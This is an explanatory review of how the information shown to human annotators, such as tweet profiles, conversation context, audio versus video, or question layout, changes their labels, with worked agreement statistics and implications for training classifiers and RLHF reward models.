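# How the information shown to human raters changes their labels, and how training can account for it

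## What does it mean for a label to depend on what the rater was shown?

Many machine-learning systems learn from examples that people have labelled. A *rater* looks at an *item* (a post, an image, a scan, a chatbot's answer) and records a judgement about it. Engineers train a model to make the same kind of judgement about unlabelled items. The *information condition* is whatever the rater has in view while judging: the item alone, the item with some background, or only part of the item. Raters who work under different information conditions often label the same item differently. If the training data doesn't record the condition, the people who use it cannot tell whether raters disagreed because they saw different information, were careless, or held different opinions.

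*ConStance* (Joseph, Friedland and colleagues, 2017) explains stance detection, the task of working out which side an author is on, with a tweet from the 2016 US presidential campaign: "Settling in for #debatenight Hoping to hear an adult conversation." The two sides here are Donald Trump's and Hillary Clinton's. The tweet's words favour neither candidate, but its author's profile describes a "Stereotypical Iowan who enjoys Hillary Clinton, progressive politics" and lists @HillaryForIA among past affiliations.

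So a rater who sees only the tweet should answer "neutral" or "don't know", a rater who also sees the profile should answer "Clinton", and both have read correctly what they were shown. Joseph and colleagues want the user's own stance, which they treat as a stable fact about the person, so they count the first answer as an error caused by lack of context. How much context a rater needs varies from tweet to tweet. One of their other examples calls Clinton "crooked" and adds a hashtag about locking her up, so the rater doesn't need the profile. Another mocks the debate's moderator for failing to keep Trump on topic, which could have come from either side until the rater notices Pepe the frog, a symbol of the American alt-right, in the author's profile picture.

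### From raters' answers to training data

Individual raters sometimes make mistakes, so most projects collect several labels per item and combine them, usually by majority vote. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, did this with 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana. Three native speakers labelled each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. If at least two of them agreed, the tweet got the label they chose. If all three differed, the researchers left the tweet out of the data for training classifiers. Training a classifier means adjusting it until its predictions match the combined labels as closely as possible. It is then tested on items held back from training.

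Giving each item a single "hard" label is still the more common practice, according to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026). A soft label keeps the proportions of the raters' answers, such as two-thirds negative and one-third neutral. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, connect the hard label to an old belief in their field that each item has one "gold" answer and that disagreement is noise to remove. Soft labels keep the disagreement but don't show what caused it. A two-to-one split can mean that the item is ambiguous or that two raters saw the profile and the third did not.

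Projects check their labels by measuring how often raters agree. Suppose two raters each sort 100 tweets into "takes a side" and "takes no side". Both say "side" for 20 tweets, both say "no side" for 60, and they split on the other 20, ten in each direction. Their percentage agreement is 80%. But each of them says "no side" 70% of the time, so two people labelling at random in those proportions would still agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 of the tweets. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the room above chance the raters fill:

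κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The Setswana project used a variant that sets the chance level from the number of available labels. Joseph and colleagues used a simpler measure, the average share of an item's labels that match the majority, which does not correct for chance. With three raters, a two-to-one split scores 0.67, so values on this measure tend to be high and should not be read as kappas.

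All of these measures can miss errors that raters share because they lack the same information. If ten raters see the debate-night tweet without the profile, all ten may answer "neutral", in which case they agree perfectly but are wrong about the user's stance. *Within-condition agreement* is how often raters with the same information give an item the same label, and *cross-condition agreement* is how often labels of the same item match when the raters had different information. Within-condition agreement can be high even when cross-condition agreement is very low, and a project that uses only one information condition can measure only within-condition agreement.

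### Notation

We write *x* for the item, *c* for the information condition, *r* for the label the rater reports and *y* for the true label. For the debate-night tweet, *c* might be "tweet only" or "tweet plus profile", and *r* is whatever label the rater ticks. The true label *y* is "Clinton" if the task is to find the user's stance, but "neutral" if the task is to describe the tweet. Nobody observes *y* directly, and for some tasks people dispute whether a single *y* exists.

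Ordinary training takes pairs of items and labels and fits P(*r* | *x*), the probability of each label given the item. What raters actually do is better described by P(*r* | *x*, *c*), the probability of each label given the item and what was on the screen beside it. The two are related by an average over conditions:

P(*r* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> P(*c* | *x*) P(*r* | *x*, *c*)

The weights P(*c* | *x*) are the shares of the item's labels that came from each condition. Suppose 90% of raters who see only the debate-night tweet answer "neutral", against 10% of those who also see the profile. If half the labels come from each condition, P(neutral | *x*) is 0.5. If nine-tenths come from the tweet-only condition, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The probability that the model has to learn differs between the two cases only because the project's schedule differs; the tweet, its author and the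 raters' habits are the same.

Dropping *c* does no harm if the information makes no difference to the label. It also causes no inconsistency if every rater had the same information, but the model then learns what raters report under that one condition, which may still be the wrong answer about *y*. Putting *c* back describes the reported labels correctly, but it does not by itself reveal the true label, because P(*r* | *x*, *c*) still describes what raters report.

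### Other things that move a label

What raters were shown is only one reason why two labels of the same item can differ. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, note that existing taxonomies attribute differences other than errors to the rater, the item, or the guidelines and setting. What raters were shown is part of the setting, and an experiment on its effect has to keep the other factors constant.

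Labels can depend a good deal on who the raters are. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected toxicity judgements on 6,822 posts about eight social groups, with half of the judgements from members of the group discussed and half from outsiders. Members and outsiders judged the same posts and disagreed on 27.5% of them. Outsiders called posts toxic more often overall, but for posts about Asian people they more often missed harm that members saw. Demographic effects are not always so easy to find. Maurer and colleagues analysed two datasets of hateful and offensive posts with a statistical model that gives every rater and every post its own baseline, and no rater trait had a clear effect by itself in either dataset. They did find effects that depended on both the rater and the post. In one dataset, for example, hateful words raised older raters' ratings more than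 younger raters'.

Labels also depend on the question raters are asked, even when two questions seem equivalent. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote simple rules for four settings, including a school meal policy and an apartment building's rules about dogs. They asked some participants whether the features that a rule forbids were present (is this meal high in sugar?) and others whether the item broke the rule. Each setting had 2,000 items, with 20 participants per item for each question. The share of participants whose answers implied a violation differed between the two questions by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and online comments and about 20 for meals and pets. The share was usually higher for the factual question.

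The second group had also read the rule, so they knew what the judgement was for, and that knowledge might explain why their answers differed. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore added a third group, who answered the factual questions but were also told the purpose, for instance that the meals should be "healthy and wholesome". Their answers still differed from those of the people who judged violations, and for meals and pets they did not differ significantly on average from the answers of people who had no such context. This is good evidence that the question itself affects the labels. The third group never saw the rule, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the question from the effect of knowing the rule, but it is hard to see how anyone could ask about a violation without showing the rule.

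Even the arrangement of the questions affects the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 raters to five layouts of one task. All five used the same 3,000 tweets, gave the same information about them, and defined hate speech and offensive language the same way. When raters answered the hate speech and offensive language questions on one screen, 26.8% of the labels were "hate speech". When they judged all their tweets for hate speech before judging any for offensive language, the figure was 33.5%.

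Labels can also depend on the rater's state, which can change while the person, the question and the screen stay the same. Kappa among the three Setswana raters fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, and two of the three drifted towards long runs of the same label, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as labelling on autopilot. Timing was the strongest predictor of agreement. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for tweets whose first and last labels were more than a day apart. But the raters were students who spread the later batches over more days as exams and deadlines came up, so the data cannot clearly separate the effects of tiredness and scheduling.

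### Preference labels and the rater's state

A *preference label* records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater judged better. A *reward model* is trained on many of these labels to give any single answer a score. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard version, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores, *u*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>B</sub>: P(A preferred to B) = σ(*u*<sub>A</sub> − *u*<sub>B</sub>), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same amount to every score does not change these probabilities. Developers fit the reward model by making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(*u*<sub>chosen</sub>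 − *u*<sub>rejected</sub>). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (*RLHF*) then fine-tunes a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original language model.

In the notation above, *x* is now the prompt with its two answers and *r* is "A" or "B". The logistic formula has no *c*, but the rater's choice still depends on the display, if only because, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer is just the better of the two on the screen, and both may be wrong. Some projects ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer, on an eight-point scale, and then reduce the response to a binary choice for training. Disagreement between raters is often lost too. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis that found disagreement in over 30% of the examples in two preference datasets, while major public datasets have one rater per comparison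 or a single consensus label. Outsiders can seldom reconstruct what the raters saw. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all its human preference data together with the methods used to collect it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the logistic formula to the rater's state, by which they mean things like mood, attention and strain, as opposed to lasting traits such as age or background. They let the scores depend on the state *s*:

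P(A preferred to B | *s*) = σ(*u*(A | *s*) − *u*(B | *s*))

A reward model that ignores *s* learns preferences averaged over the states its raters were in. If those states vary at random around a settled preference, their effects average out as more labels are collected. If many raters are under the same kind of strain and it shifts their choices in the same direction, more labels won't remove the shift. Suppose strain affects 20% of the labels and raises the chance of choosing A by 15 percentage points. An even split between A and B then becomes 53 to 47, and the fitted gap in scores goes from 0 to about 0.12. Raters who share an employer and a schedule may also resemble one another, which makes such a shift harder to measure but doesn't make it larger. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within groups, the labels are about as informative as labels from 48 independent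 raters. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters under sustained psychological strain come to favour answers that validate the user's feelings immediately and put off practical advice. They say they have no direct evidence of this shift in preference raters, since what is known about strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling. One of their five predictions is that raters' preference for validating answers grows with their exposure to distressing content, but testing it requires records that only the companies hold. For outsiders, they propose auditing finished models with 200 prompts, a quarter of them neutral and the rest about trauma, loneliness or borderline safety cases. The auditors would collect at least five answers per prompt and check them for features such as how early the validation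 comes. A model that is effusive only when the user is in distress would fit the hypothesis, but the company might have designed it that way, so the audit could detect the pattern but not establish its cause.

The rater's state *s* and the information condition *c* enter the formulas in the same way, but *c* is much easier to record. Rater state has to be inferred from proxies such as session length or the share of distressing prompts in a rater's recent work. Whoever builds the labelling page decides what it shows, so they can store *c* with every label with almost no extra work.

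## How much do labels change when raters are shown different information?

Changing what raters see alters a few percent of labels for some tasks and most labels for others. Labels change most when the answer depends on something outside the item, such as what a user had asked for, and least when nearly every item is clear from its own words. Some of the change in published figures may be ordinary disagreement, since raters also disagree when they all see the same information, and few experiments measured that disagreement in a way that lets a reader subtract it.

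### Six views of the same tweets

Joseph and colleagues ran their stance experiment on 562 political tweets from the last months of the 2016 campaign. Each tweet was by a different user, whom they had matched to a voter registration record. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, judged every tweet under six information conditions, with at least three labels per tweet in each condition. Each worker got 40 tweets with the conditions mixed at random, so differences between conditions are unlikely to come from differences between workers. The researchers asked about Clinton for half the tweets and about Trump for the other half. They counted opposing one candidate as supporting the other, and reduced a five-point scale to three labels: Trump, Clinton, and neutral or don't know.

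| What raters saw besides the tweet | Average share of labels matching the majority |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.84 |
| Profile picture, name and handle | 0.83 |
| The same, plus the profile description | 0.82 |
| The user's two previous tweets | 0.84 |
| The user's two previous political tweets | 0.88 |
| The party the user had registered with | 0.88 |
| All labels combined | 0.77 |

Only the two most openly political kinds of context raised agreement among raters who saw the same information, compared with raters who saw the tweet alone, and both increases were statistically significant. The profile settles the debate-night example, but it did not raise agreement on average.

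Raters within each condition mostly agreed with one another, but the majority label often differed between conditions. Joseph and colleagues found that the majority labels from all six conditions matched for only 43% of tweets. Classifiers trained on the different sets of labels also varied in accuracy.

### How many labels would have changed anyway?

The 43% looks very low, but six groups of raters would not match on every tweet even if they all saw the same thing. Suppose every tweet has a usual answer, which each rater gives with probability 0.8, and one other answer, which the rater gives otherwise. On average, 84% of the labels in a group of three then match the group's majority, which is the score in the table for the bare tweet. The majority label is the usual answer with probability

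0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Two groups of three will therefore produce the same majority label for about 81% of the tweets (0.896² + 0.104²), and six groups will all agree on about 52% (0.896⁶). So in this example, nearly half the tweets fail the test Joseph and colleagues applied, even though every group saw the same information.

The figure can be even lower if some tweets are harder than others. For example, if raters always agree on 36% of the tweets and label the rest as if by coin toss, the average score is again 0.84, but six groups match on only about 38% of tweets.

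The drop to 0.77 for the combined labels has a similar problem. The majority of three labels matches those three labels fairly well, partly by chance, and this chance agreement mostly disappears with 18 labels. In the first version of the example, combining 18 labels lowers the score from 0.84 to about 0.80 even though the information shown to raters stays the same.

These toy numbers assume two possible answers, while the real task had three. The significant differences in agreement are separate evidence that context affected the raters, but neither the 43% nor the 0.77 measures the size of the effect. Measuring it would have required a second group of raters in each condition. If two groups who saw the bare tweet matched on 81% of tweets, while a group with the bare tweet and a group with the profile matched on 65%, the 16-point difference would be a fair estimate of the profile's effect.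 The same-condition comparison must also resemble the main one in other ways, such as the number of raters per group. If the same people label the items under both conditions, the right baseline is the same people labelling twice under one condition.

### Emotion in voices and faces

*The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)* contains 7,356 recordings of 24 actors speaking or singing short sentences with an assigned emotion. Nearly every performance comes as sound alone, silent video, and video with sound. In the main test, 247 students chose the emotion they perceived from a list, giving ten ratings per recording. They chose the emotion the actor had intended 60% of the time from sound alone, 75% from silent video and 81% from video with sound.

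Another 72 students each rated 102 recordings, took a 20-minute break and rated the same recordings again. Some of their individual answers changed (kappa between the two rounds was about 0.73), but the share of correct answers rose only from 70% to 72% for speech and stayed at 71% for song. The 21-point gap between sound alone and the full recording is far larger than the change from repeating the ratings.

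That gap varies a great deal from one emotion to another. For sentences that the actors spoke with strong emotion, the share of correct answers was:

| Intended emotion | Sound | Picture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 91% | 92% | 94% |
| Happiness | 44% | 89% | 84% |
| Disgust | 54% | 68% | 88% |
| Calm | 75% | 58% | 72% |

Raters easily recognized strong anger from either the voice or the face. They recognized happiness mostly from the face, and did slightly worse when they could also hear the voice. At normal intensity, even anger depends on the condition, with 59% correct from sound and 78% from the picture. The information condition would therefore seem hardly to matter in a dataset of furious voices, but to matter a lot in one of cheerful voices.

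Cao, Cooper and colleagues (2017) collected similar ratings online from 2,443 people for *Crowd Sourced Emotional Multimodal Actors Dataset (CREMA-D)*. Each person rated 90 different clips, 30 with sound only, 30 with picture only and 30 with both. According to the RAVDESS paper, which compares the two datasets, CREMA-D's raters recognised the intended emotion in 41% of cases from sound, 58% from the picture and 64% from both. Recognition was lower than in RAVDESS for all three formats, but the order and the size of the gap were about the same.

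### Judging a reply without the conversation

A reply in a conversation can be hard to judge without what came before it. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, tested this with 40 dialogues in which one person, acting as a computer system, recommends films to another. Raters saw one reply from each dialogue with none, some or all of the earlier conversation. Three raters judged whether the recommended film was relevant to the user's request (yes or no), and three judged how useful the reply was (very, somewhat or not). In every condition, the usefulness raters also saw the user's next message, but the relevance raters did not.

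| | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa with no preceding talk | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Kappa with some | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Kappa with all | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Labels matching, none and some | 58.54% | 41.71% |
| Labels matching, some and all | 68.29% | 28.3% |
| Labels matching, none and all | 60.98% | 14.63% |

As a rough baseline, if "relevant" and "not relevant" were equally common, a kappa of 0.53 would mean that two raters without context agreed on about 76% of the replies, and a kappa of 0.70 would mean that two raters with the whole conversation agreed on 85%. The relevance labels from the two conditions matched on only 61% of the replies, which suggests a real but moderate shift.

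The result for usefulness is much more extreme. The ratings matched on 14.63% of replies, or about six out of 40, while choosing at random among three equally common ratings would produce a match on a third. Careless rating could not easily push the figure so far below chance, so the ratings must have moved in a consistent direction. Siro and colleagues found that raters who didn't see the conversation rated more replies as relevant and more as useful, apparently because they had no grounds for marking a reply down. The exact percentage is unreliable because there were so few dialogues. A larger sample of the same kind could plausibly give anything from about 7% to 29%, all of which is below a third.

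More context also raised agreement on relevance but lowered it on usefulness. Users in these dialogues tend to state their tastes early, so raters agreed more about relevance with each extra piece of the conversation. Usefulness raters agreed fairly well from the start, because they could see from the user's next message how the user had received the reply. The full conversation sometimes contradicted that message. For example, the system might recommend a film that the user had already seen or mentioned, and the user might then promise to watch it. Raters split over such cases, and kappa for usefulness fell from 0.68 to 0.56.

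Siro and colleagues also replaced the conversation with shorter text. When raters saw only the user's first request for a film, kappa was 0.75 for relevance and 0.71 for usefulness, higher than with any amount of conversation. It was 0.60 and 0.63 with a summary by the language model GPT-4, and 0.51 and 0.53 with GPT-4's description of what the user wanted. Relevance labels from these three short versions matched one another on only 59% to 66% of the replies, so labels can depend on which short version raters see.

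A companion study, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (2024), tested the effect of showing raters the user's next message, which the usefulness raters in the first experiment always saw. Crowdworkers and language models rated replies with and without it for relevance, usefulness, interestingness and explanation quality. The message changed both groups' ratings. For crowdworkers, it mainly affected usefulness and interestingness, and their usefulness ratings closely followed what the user had said. Seeing the message also made crowdworkers agree more with one another when the user's request was ambiguous or complex. Usefulness therefore depends on what comes after a reply as well as what came before, which helps explain why ratings of it are so sensitive to what raters are shown.

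### Comments that answer other comments

For some categories, the surrounding conversation is part of the definition. Counter-speech is a comment that challenges hate in another comment, so a rater who can't see that other comment has to guess what it said. For *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) collected 6,846 pairs of Reddit comments, each a comment and a reply. One group of 375 raters read both comments and labelled the reply as hate, counter-hate or neutral. A separate group of 299 saw only the reply. In one pair, a man complains that all women are stupid and hateful, and the reply suggests, with an insult, that they may have good reason to treat him badly. The reply counts as hate when read alone but as counter-hate when read with the complaint.

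Raters labelled comments both with and without seeing the earlier comment. Only 26.2% of the comments labelled counter-hate when the earlier comment was shown kept that label when it was hidden, while 55.1% became neutral and 18.7% became hate. The label stayed the same for 57.4% of hate comments and 82.2% of neutral ones. About 49% of the comments were neutral, 28% hate and 23% counter-hate, so these rates imply that about 38% of all labels changed. That is fewer than Yu and colleagues suggest when they write that judgements changed for most comments.

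Even the 38% would not apply to ordinary Reddit threads, because Yu and colleagues searched for pairs in which at least one comment contained a hateful word. They also removed the least reliable raters one by one until agreement reached a set level, so their agreement scores are a poor measure of how much raters would normally disagree. Counter-hate may also be harder to label, in which case some of the gap between 26% and 82% is not due to context.

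### Offensive language

The shifts are much smaller in randomly chosen comments. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave two groups of raters the same 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, with three raters per comment in each group. One group also saw the preceding comment and the discussion's title. The labels differed for 13 comments (5.2%). Nine were labeled toxic only with context, and four only without it.

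Raters judged most of the 250 comments harmless with or without context, which keeps that percentage low. They found 11 toxic comments without context and 16 with it, but only seven comments were on both lists. The two groups therefore disagreed on 13 of the 20 comments that either called toxic. Nobody relabelled the comments under the same condition, so some of those 13 differences may be ordinary disagreement between raters. The group with context also had to say whether the preceding comment was more, less or equally toxic. Pavlopoulos and colleagues added this question because raters in earlier trials had tended to ignore longer context, but it may also have made the group look harder for toxicity.

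In a larger follow-up by the same team, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021), five new raters judged each of 10,000 posts with the preceding post shown. Ten raters had already judged each post alone. When the ratings were reduced to a yes-or-no label, 94.7% of the posts kept the same label. The share of raters who called a post toxic fell for 24.3% of posts and rose for 9.6%, partly because the number of raters changed from ten to five. For example, a post that one of the ten raters had called toxic scored 10%, but five raters can only produce multiples of 20%, so its score had to change whatever they saw.

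Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak (2022), in *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech*, object that both of these comparisons changed the raters as well as the context. In their own experiment, the same ten students, all with long experience of labelling hate speech, labelled 10,759 YouTube comments about Covid-19 in two rounds. In the first round, they read whole discussion threads in order. Two weeks later, they saw the comments one at a time in random order. Two students labelled each comment in each round, and no student labelled the same comment twice.

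Raters called 71.6% of the comments acceptable in context and 74.1% out of context. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.03. Median agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, rose from 0.582 out of context to 0.617 in context. Most of the gain came from replies, where agreement rose from 0.548 to 0.600.

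The rarest label, "violent", changed most between the round with context and the round without it. Ljubešić and colleagues paired each label from one round with the labels that the same comment got in the other. In 62 pairs the comment was labelled violent in context and acceptable out of context, in 23 it was the reverse, and in only 52 was it labelled violent both times. One commenter wrote that it was a good time to disinfect the room with a bomb. Both students who knew that the video showed the US president meeting members of Congress labelled this violent, and both who didn't know labelled it acceptable. With agreement between raters (alpha) near 0.6, many of the individual changes must be ordinary disagreement, but that would not readily produce 62 changes in one direction and 23 in the other.

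Context can also make comments look much less offensive. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) had crowdworkers from the same pool label 8,018 tweets twice, about three months apart, once with the earlier thread and once without it. The workers called 1,472 tweets abusive (18%) when they saw them alone and 800 (10%) when they saw the thread. So at least 672 labels changed, and more if some tweets went from not abusive to abusive. Much of the drop involved swearing. The correlation between containing a swear word and being labeled abusive was 0.77 without the thread and 0.39 with it. Raters who saw the thread could often tell that friends were joking.

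Menini and colleagues note that tweets with more of the thread before them got fewer abusive labels. Part of that difference existed before raters saw the threads. Raters who saw only the tweets labeled 20% of them abusive when the thread had one earlier tweet and 14% when it had six or more. Once they saw the threads, these shares fell to 12% and 6%. The proportional drop was larger for the long threads (56% against 42%), so the extra context also seems to have had some effect.

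Ljubešić and colleagues describe a trend in earlier work for raters to label more content as hateful when they see its context. The results above don't support a general trend, since toxicity scores fell more often than they rose in the data of Xenos and colleagues, and abusive labels fell by nearly half on Twitter. The direction of the change probably depends on the material, since context makes friendly swearing look less harmful but a veiled threat in a hostile thread look more harmful.

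Information about the author can affect labels as much as the conversation does. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, gave 1,351 tweets to three separate groups of raters and collected five ratings per tweet in each group. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the control group's ratings said that the tweet could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when raters were told which dialect the tweet was probably in, and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. Ratings saying that the tweet offended the raters themselves fell from 26.9% to 23.2% and 18.0%, and only the effect of mentioning race was significant. The instructions also told raters how to use the information they were given. Some raters may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge.

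Telling raters more about the task, rather than the item, may change their opinions without making them more consistent. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Roß, Rist and colleagues (2016) asked two groups of internet users to judge messages about the European refugee crisis, and first showed one group a definition of hate speech. That group's opinions moved partly towards the definition, but agreement was very low in both groups.

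### One answer at a time or two side by side

Raters see an alternative when they compare two answers but not when they score one alone. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether this matters for preference data. They used 720 conversations from a public Anthropic dataset, each with two possible answers from a language model. Thirty-three students scored answers individually from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose the better answer in each pair, or neither. Two students judged each item, and each student judged the same items in both formats.

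A student's separate scores for two answers imply a preference between them, which can be compared with a direct choice. Two different students' scores implied the same preference for 54% of the pairs (kappa 0.38), and their direct choices agreed for 59% (kappa 0.40). The preference implied by a student's scores matched that student's own direct choice for 60% of the pairs (kappa 0.50).

Students agreed with themselves across formats only a little more than they agreed with one another within a format. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things. That is possible, but no student judged the same items twice in the same format, so it is unclear how much of the inconsistency the format caused. If students would contradict themselves on 40% of the pairs even when the format stayed the same, the format has no visible effect, whereas a rate of only 10% would mean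 it has a large one.

They also found that the items raters disagreed on most strongly were mostly different in the two formats, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only two raters per item, strong disagreement is partly due to chance, so some of these items would change even if the same format were repeated.

### Why people post links

Repeat labels are even more important when researchers choose items because raters had trouble with them. In *Why They Link*, Lan, Aljebreen and Dragut (2026) asked five crowdworkers why the writer of each of 1,000 tweets had included a link. The workers chose from six categories, such as promoting something, sharing news or taking part in a discussion. Replies made up 25% of the tweets but 39% of those on which the workers reached no majority or were uncertain. The researchers then gave 83 of these unclear replies to the same five workers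 and to five new ones, along with the tweet each reply answered. The original workers reached a majority on 80% of the replies and the new workers on 78%.

Some of these tweets would have reached a majority on a second attempt without the thread. If five raters choose at random among three equally good categories, one category will get at least three votes 63% of the time. Lan and colleagues did not repeat the labelling without the thread, so context could have contributed much less than 80% suggests. One of their examples is more persuasive than the total. Without the thread, the five workers split their votes among promoting something, offering help and sharing information. With it, three of them chose taking part in a discussion, which none had picked before.

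## Does more information give better labels?

Showing raters more information can make their labels better or worse. In theory, extra information never hurts on average if it is free and the person using it reasons perfectly. Real raters don't reason perfectly, and experiments have found several ways extra information can make their judgments worse. The best evidence on how often it helps comes from radiology and forensic science, where someone can often find out what was wrong with the patient or who left the fingerprint.

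### Why free information should help

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an ideal reasoner would always choose to look at free evidence before deciding. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

To apply it to labelling, let *u*(*r*, *y*) be 1 if the reported label *r* matches the true label *y*, and 0 otherwise. Let *e* be a piece of information that the rater could look at first, such as a user's profile. Without it, the rater picks the label with the highest expected score. With it, the rater picks the best label for whatever *e* turns out to be. Averaging over the possible values of *e* gives

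Σ<sub>*e*</sub> P(*e*) max<sub>*r*</sub> E[*u*(*r*, *y*) | *e*] ≥ max<sub>*r*</sub> Σ<sub>*e*</sub> P(*e*) E[*u*(*r*, *y*) | *e*] = max<sub>*r*</sub> E[*u*(*r*, *y*)]

On the left, the rater can choose a different label for each *e*, while in the middle the rater must choose one label for all of them. A rater who can vary the label can also keep it the same, so the left can't be smaller than the middle. The two are equal if nothing the rater might see would change the label.

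Suppose a rater who sees only a tweet thinks its author is equally likely to support Trump or Clinton. Six in ten profiles lean towards one of the candidates, and the lean is right 90% of the time. The other four reveal nothing. Seeing the profile raises the rater's accuracy from 50% to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%. The guarantee covers only average accuracy, so misleading profiles will still cause the rater to get some tweets wrong.

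Labelling projects rarely meet the conditions of the proof. It assumes that extra information takes no effort to read, but a long thread takes time and attention. It also assumes that the rater is trying to give the label the project needs, which is doubtful if raters are paid per item and one answer takes less work than another. Raters' beliefs may also be too vague to express as exact probabilities, and *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's result does not carry over to people with such beliefs.

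The most important condition is that raters weigh the information correctly. The averages in the formula use the rater's own probabilities, so Good proved only that ideal reasoners *expect* to do no worse. For example, a rater might label 70% of tweets correctly from the text, then start following a cue that they believe is right 90% of the time but is actually right 60% of the time. They would expect their accuracy to rise by 20 points, but it would fall by 10.

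### How raters misuse what they see

Raters who lack the information to answer must still choose a label, so they tend to fall back on a default. In Joseph and colleagues' stance experiment, raters who saw only the tweet or the profile often chose "neutral" for users who probably supported a candidate. The default varies by task. Siro and colleagues found that raters who judged film recommendations without seeing the conversation tended to call them relevant.

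Someone writing a report may leave out a detail if nobody asks about it. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 radiology studies, including one by Cohen and Ellett of X-rays of children with feeding tubes. The position of the tube's tip appeared in 134 of 141 reports when the doctor had asked for it, but in only four of 13 when the doctor hadn't. Anyone who turned these reports into training labels might well assume that the tube was in the right place whenever a report didn't mention its position.

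Too strong a cue causes the opposite problem. Joseph and colleagues reviewed 90 tweets whose labels differed between conditions, and found that raters who had seen the user's registered party were often wrong because they paid too little attention to the text. Their statistical model of the labels also suggests that these raters saw a stance where there was none. Party is good evidence about whom someone supports, and an ideal rater would use it. But if a rater lets party decide every case, the labels contain no information from the tweets.

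Irrelevant details can also do harm by weakening the effect of relevant ones. In *The dilution effect*, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) asked people to make predictions about others, such as how likely a man was to abuse his child. Those who read a few relevant facts made more extreme predictions than those who read the same facts mixed with irrelevant details.

By Bayes' rule, an irrelevant detail should not change a rater's estimate. If someone is as likely as not to be an abuser, and the rater learns a fact that is four times as common among abusers as among other people, the probability of abuse rises to 80%. Any number of neutral facts should leave it there. But if people average their impressions of each fact, a relevant fact (80%) and a neutral one (50%) give an estimate of 65%. A long profile that is mostly about hobbies might therefore move a rater's label towards the middle of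 the scale.

There is less evidence that long context overloads raters. Raters in Pavlopoulos and colleagues' early trials tended to ignore it, but that doesn't show their accuracy fell. Joseph and colleagues deliberately chose kinds of context that would add little labeling time, so their experiment couldn't have detected overload. They also worked out some users' stances themselves from the users' full timelines, and some cases took so long that they advise against asking ordinary raters to do the same.

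### Radiologists and the patient's history

Radiologists usually know something about the patient before they read a scan, such as the symptoms and what the referring doctor suspects. *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (Loy and Irwig, 2004) reviewed 16 articles in which the same readers read the same tests with and without this kind of information. Overall, the information improved accuracy, and it never reduced accuracy significantly. Ten articles used real clinical information and six used plausible information invented by the researchers. The gain was smaller with real information, so experiments with invented histories probably overstate how much an ordinary referral note helps.

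The individual experiments that Castillo and colleagues reviewed vary a good deal:

| What the extra information was | Measure | Less information | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral and patient's chart, for various X-rays | Area under the ROC curve | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Exact site of the symptoms, for injured limbs | Readings that were correct | 72% | 80% |
| Drawing of where the foot hurt | Subtle fractures found | 67% | 73% |
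| The same drawing | Feet without a fracture read as such | 93% | 94% |
| History hinting at the abnormality, for chest X-rays | Abnormalities found | 38% | 84% |

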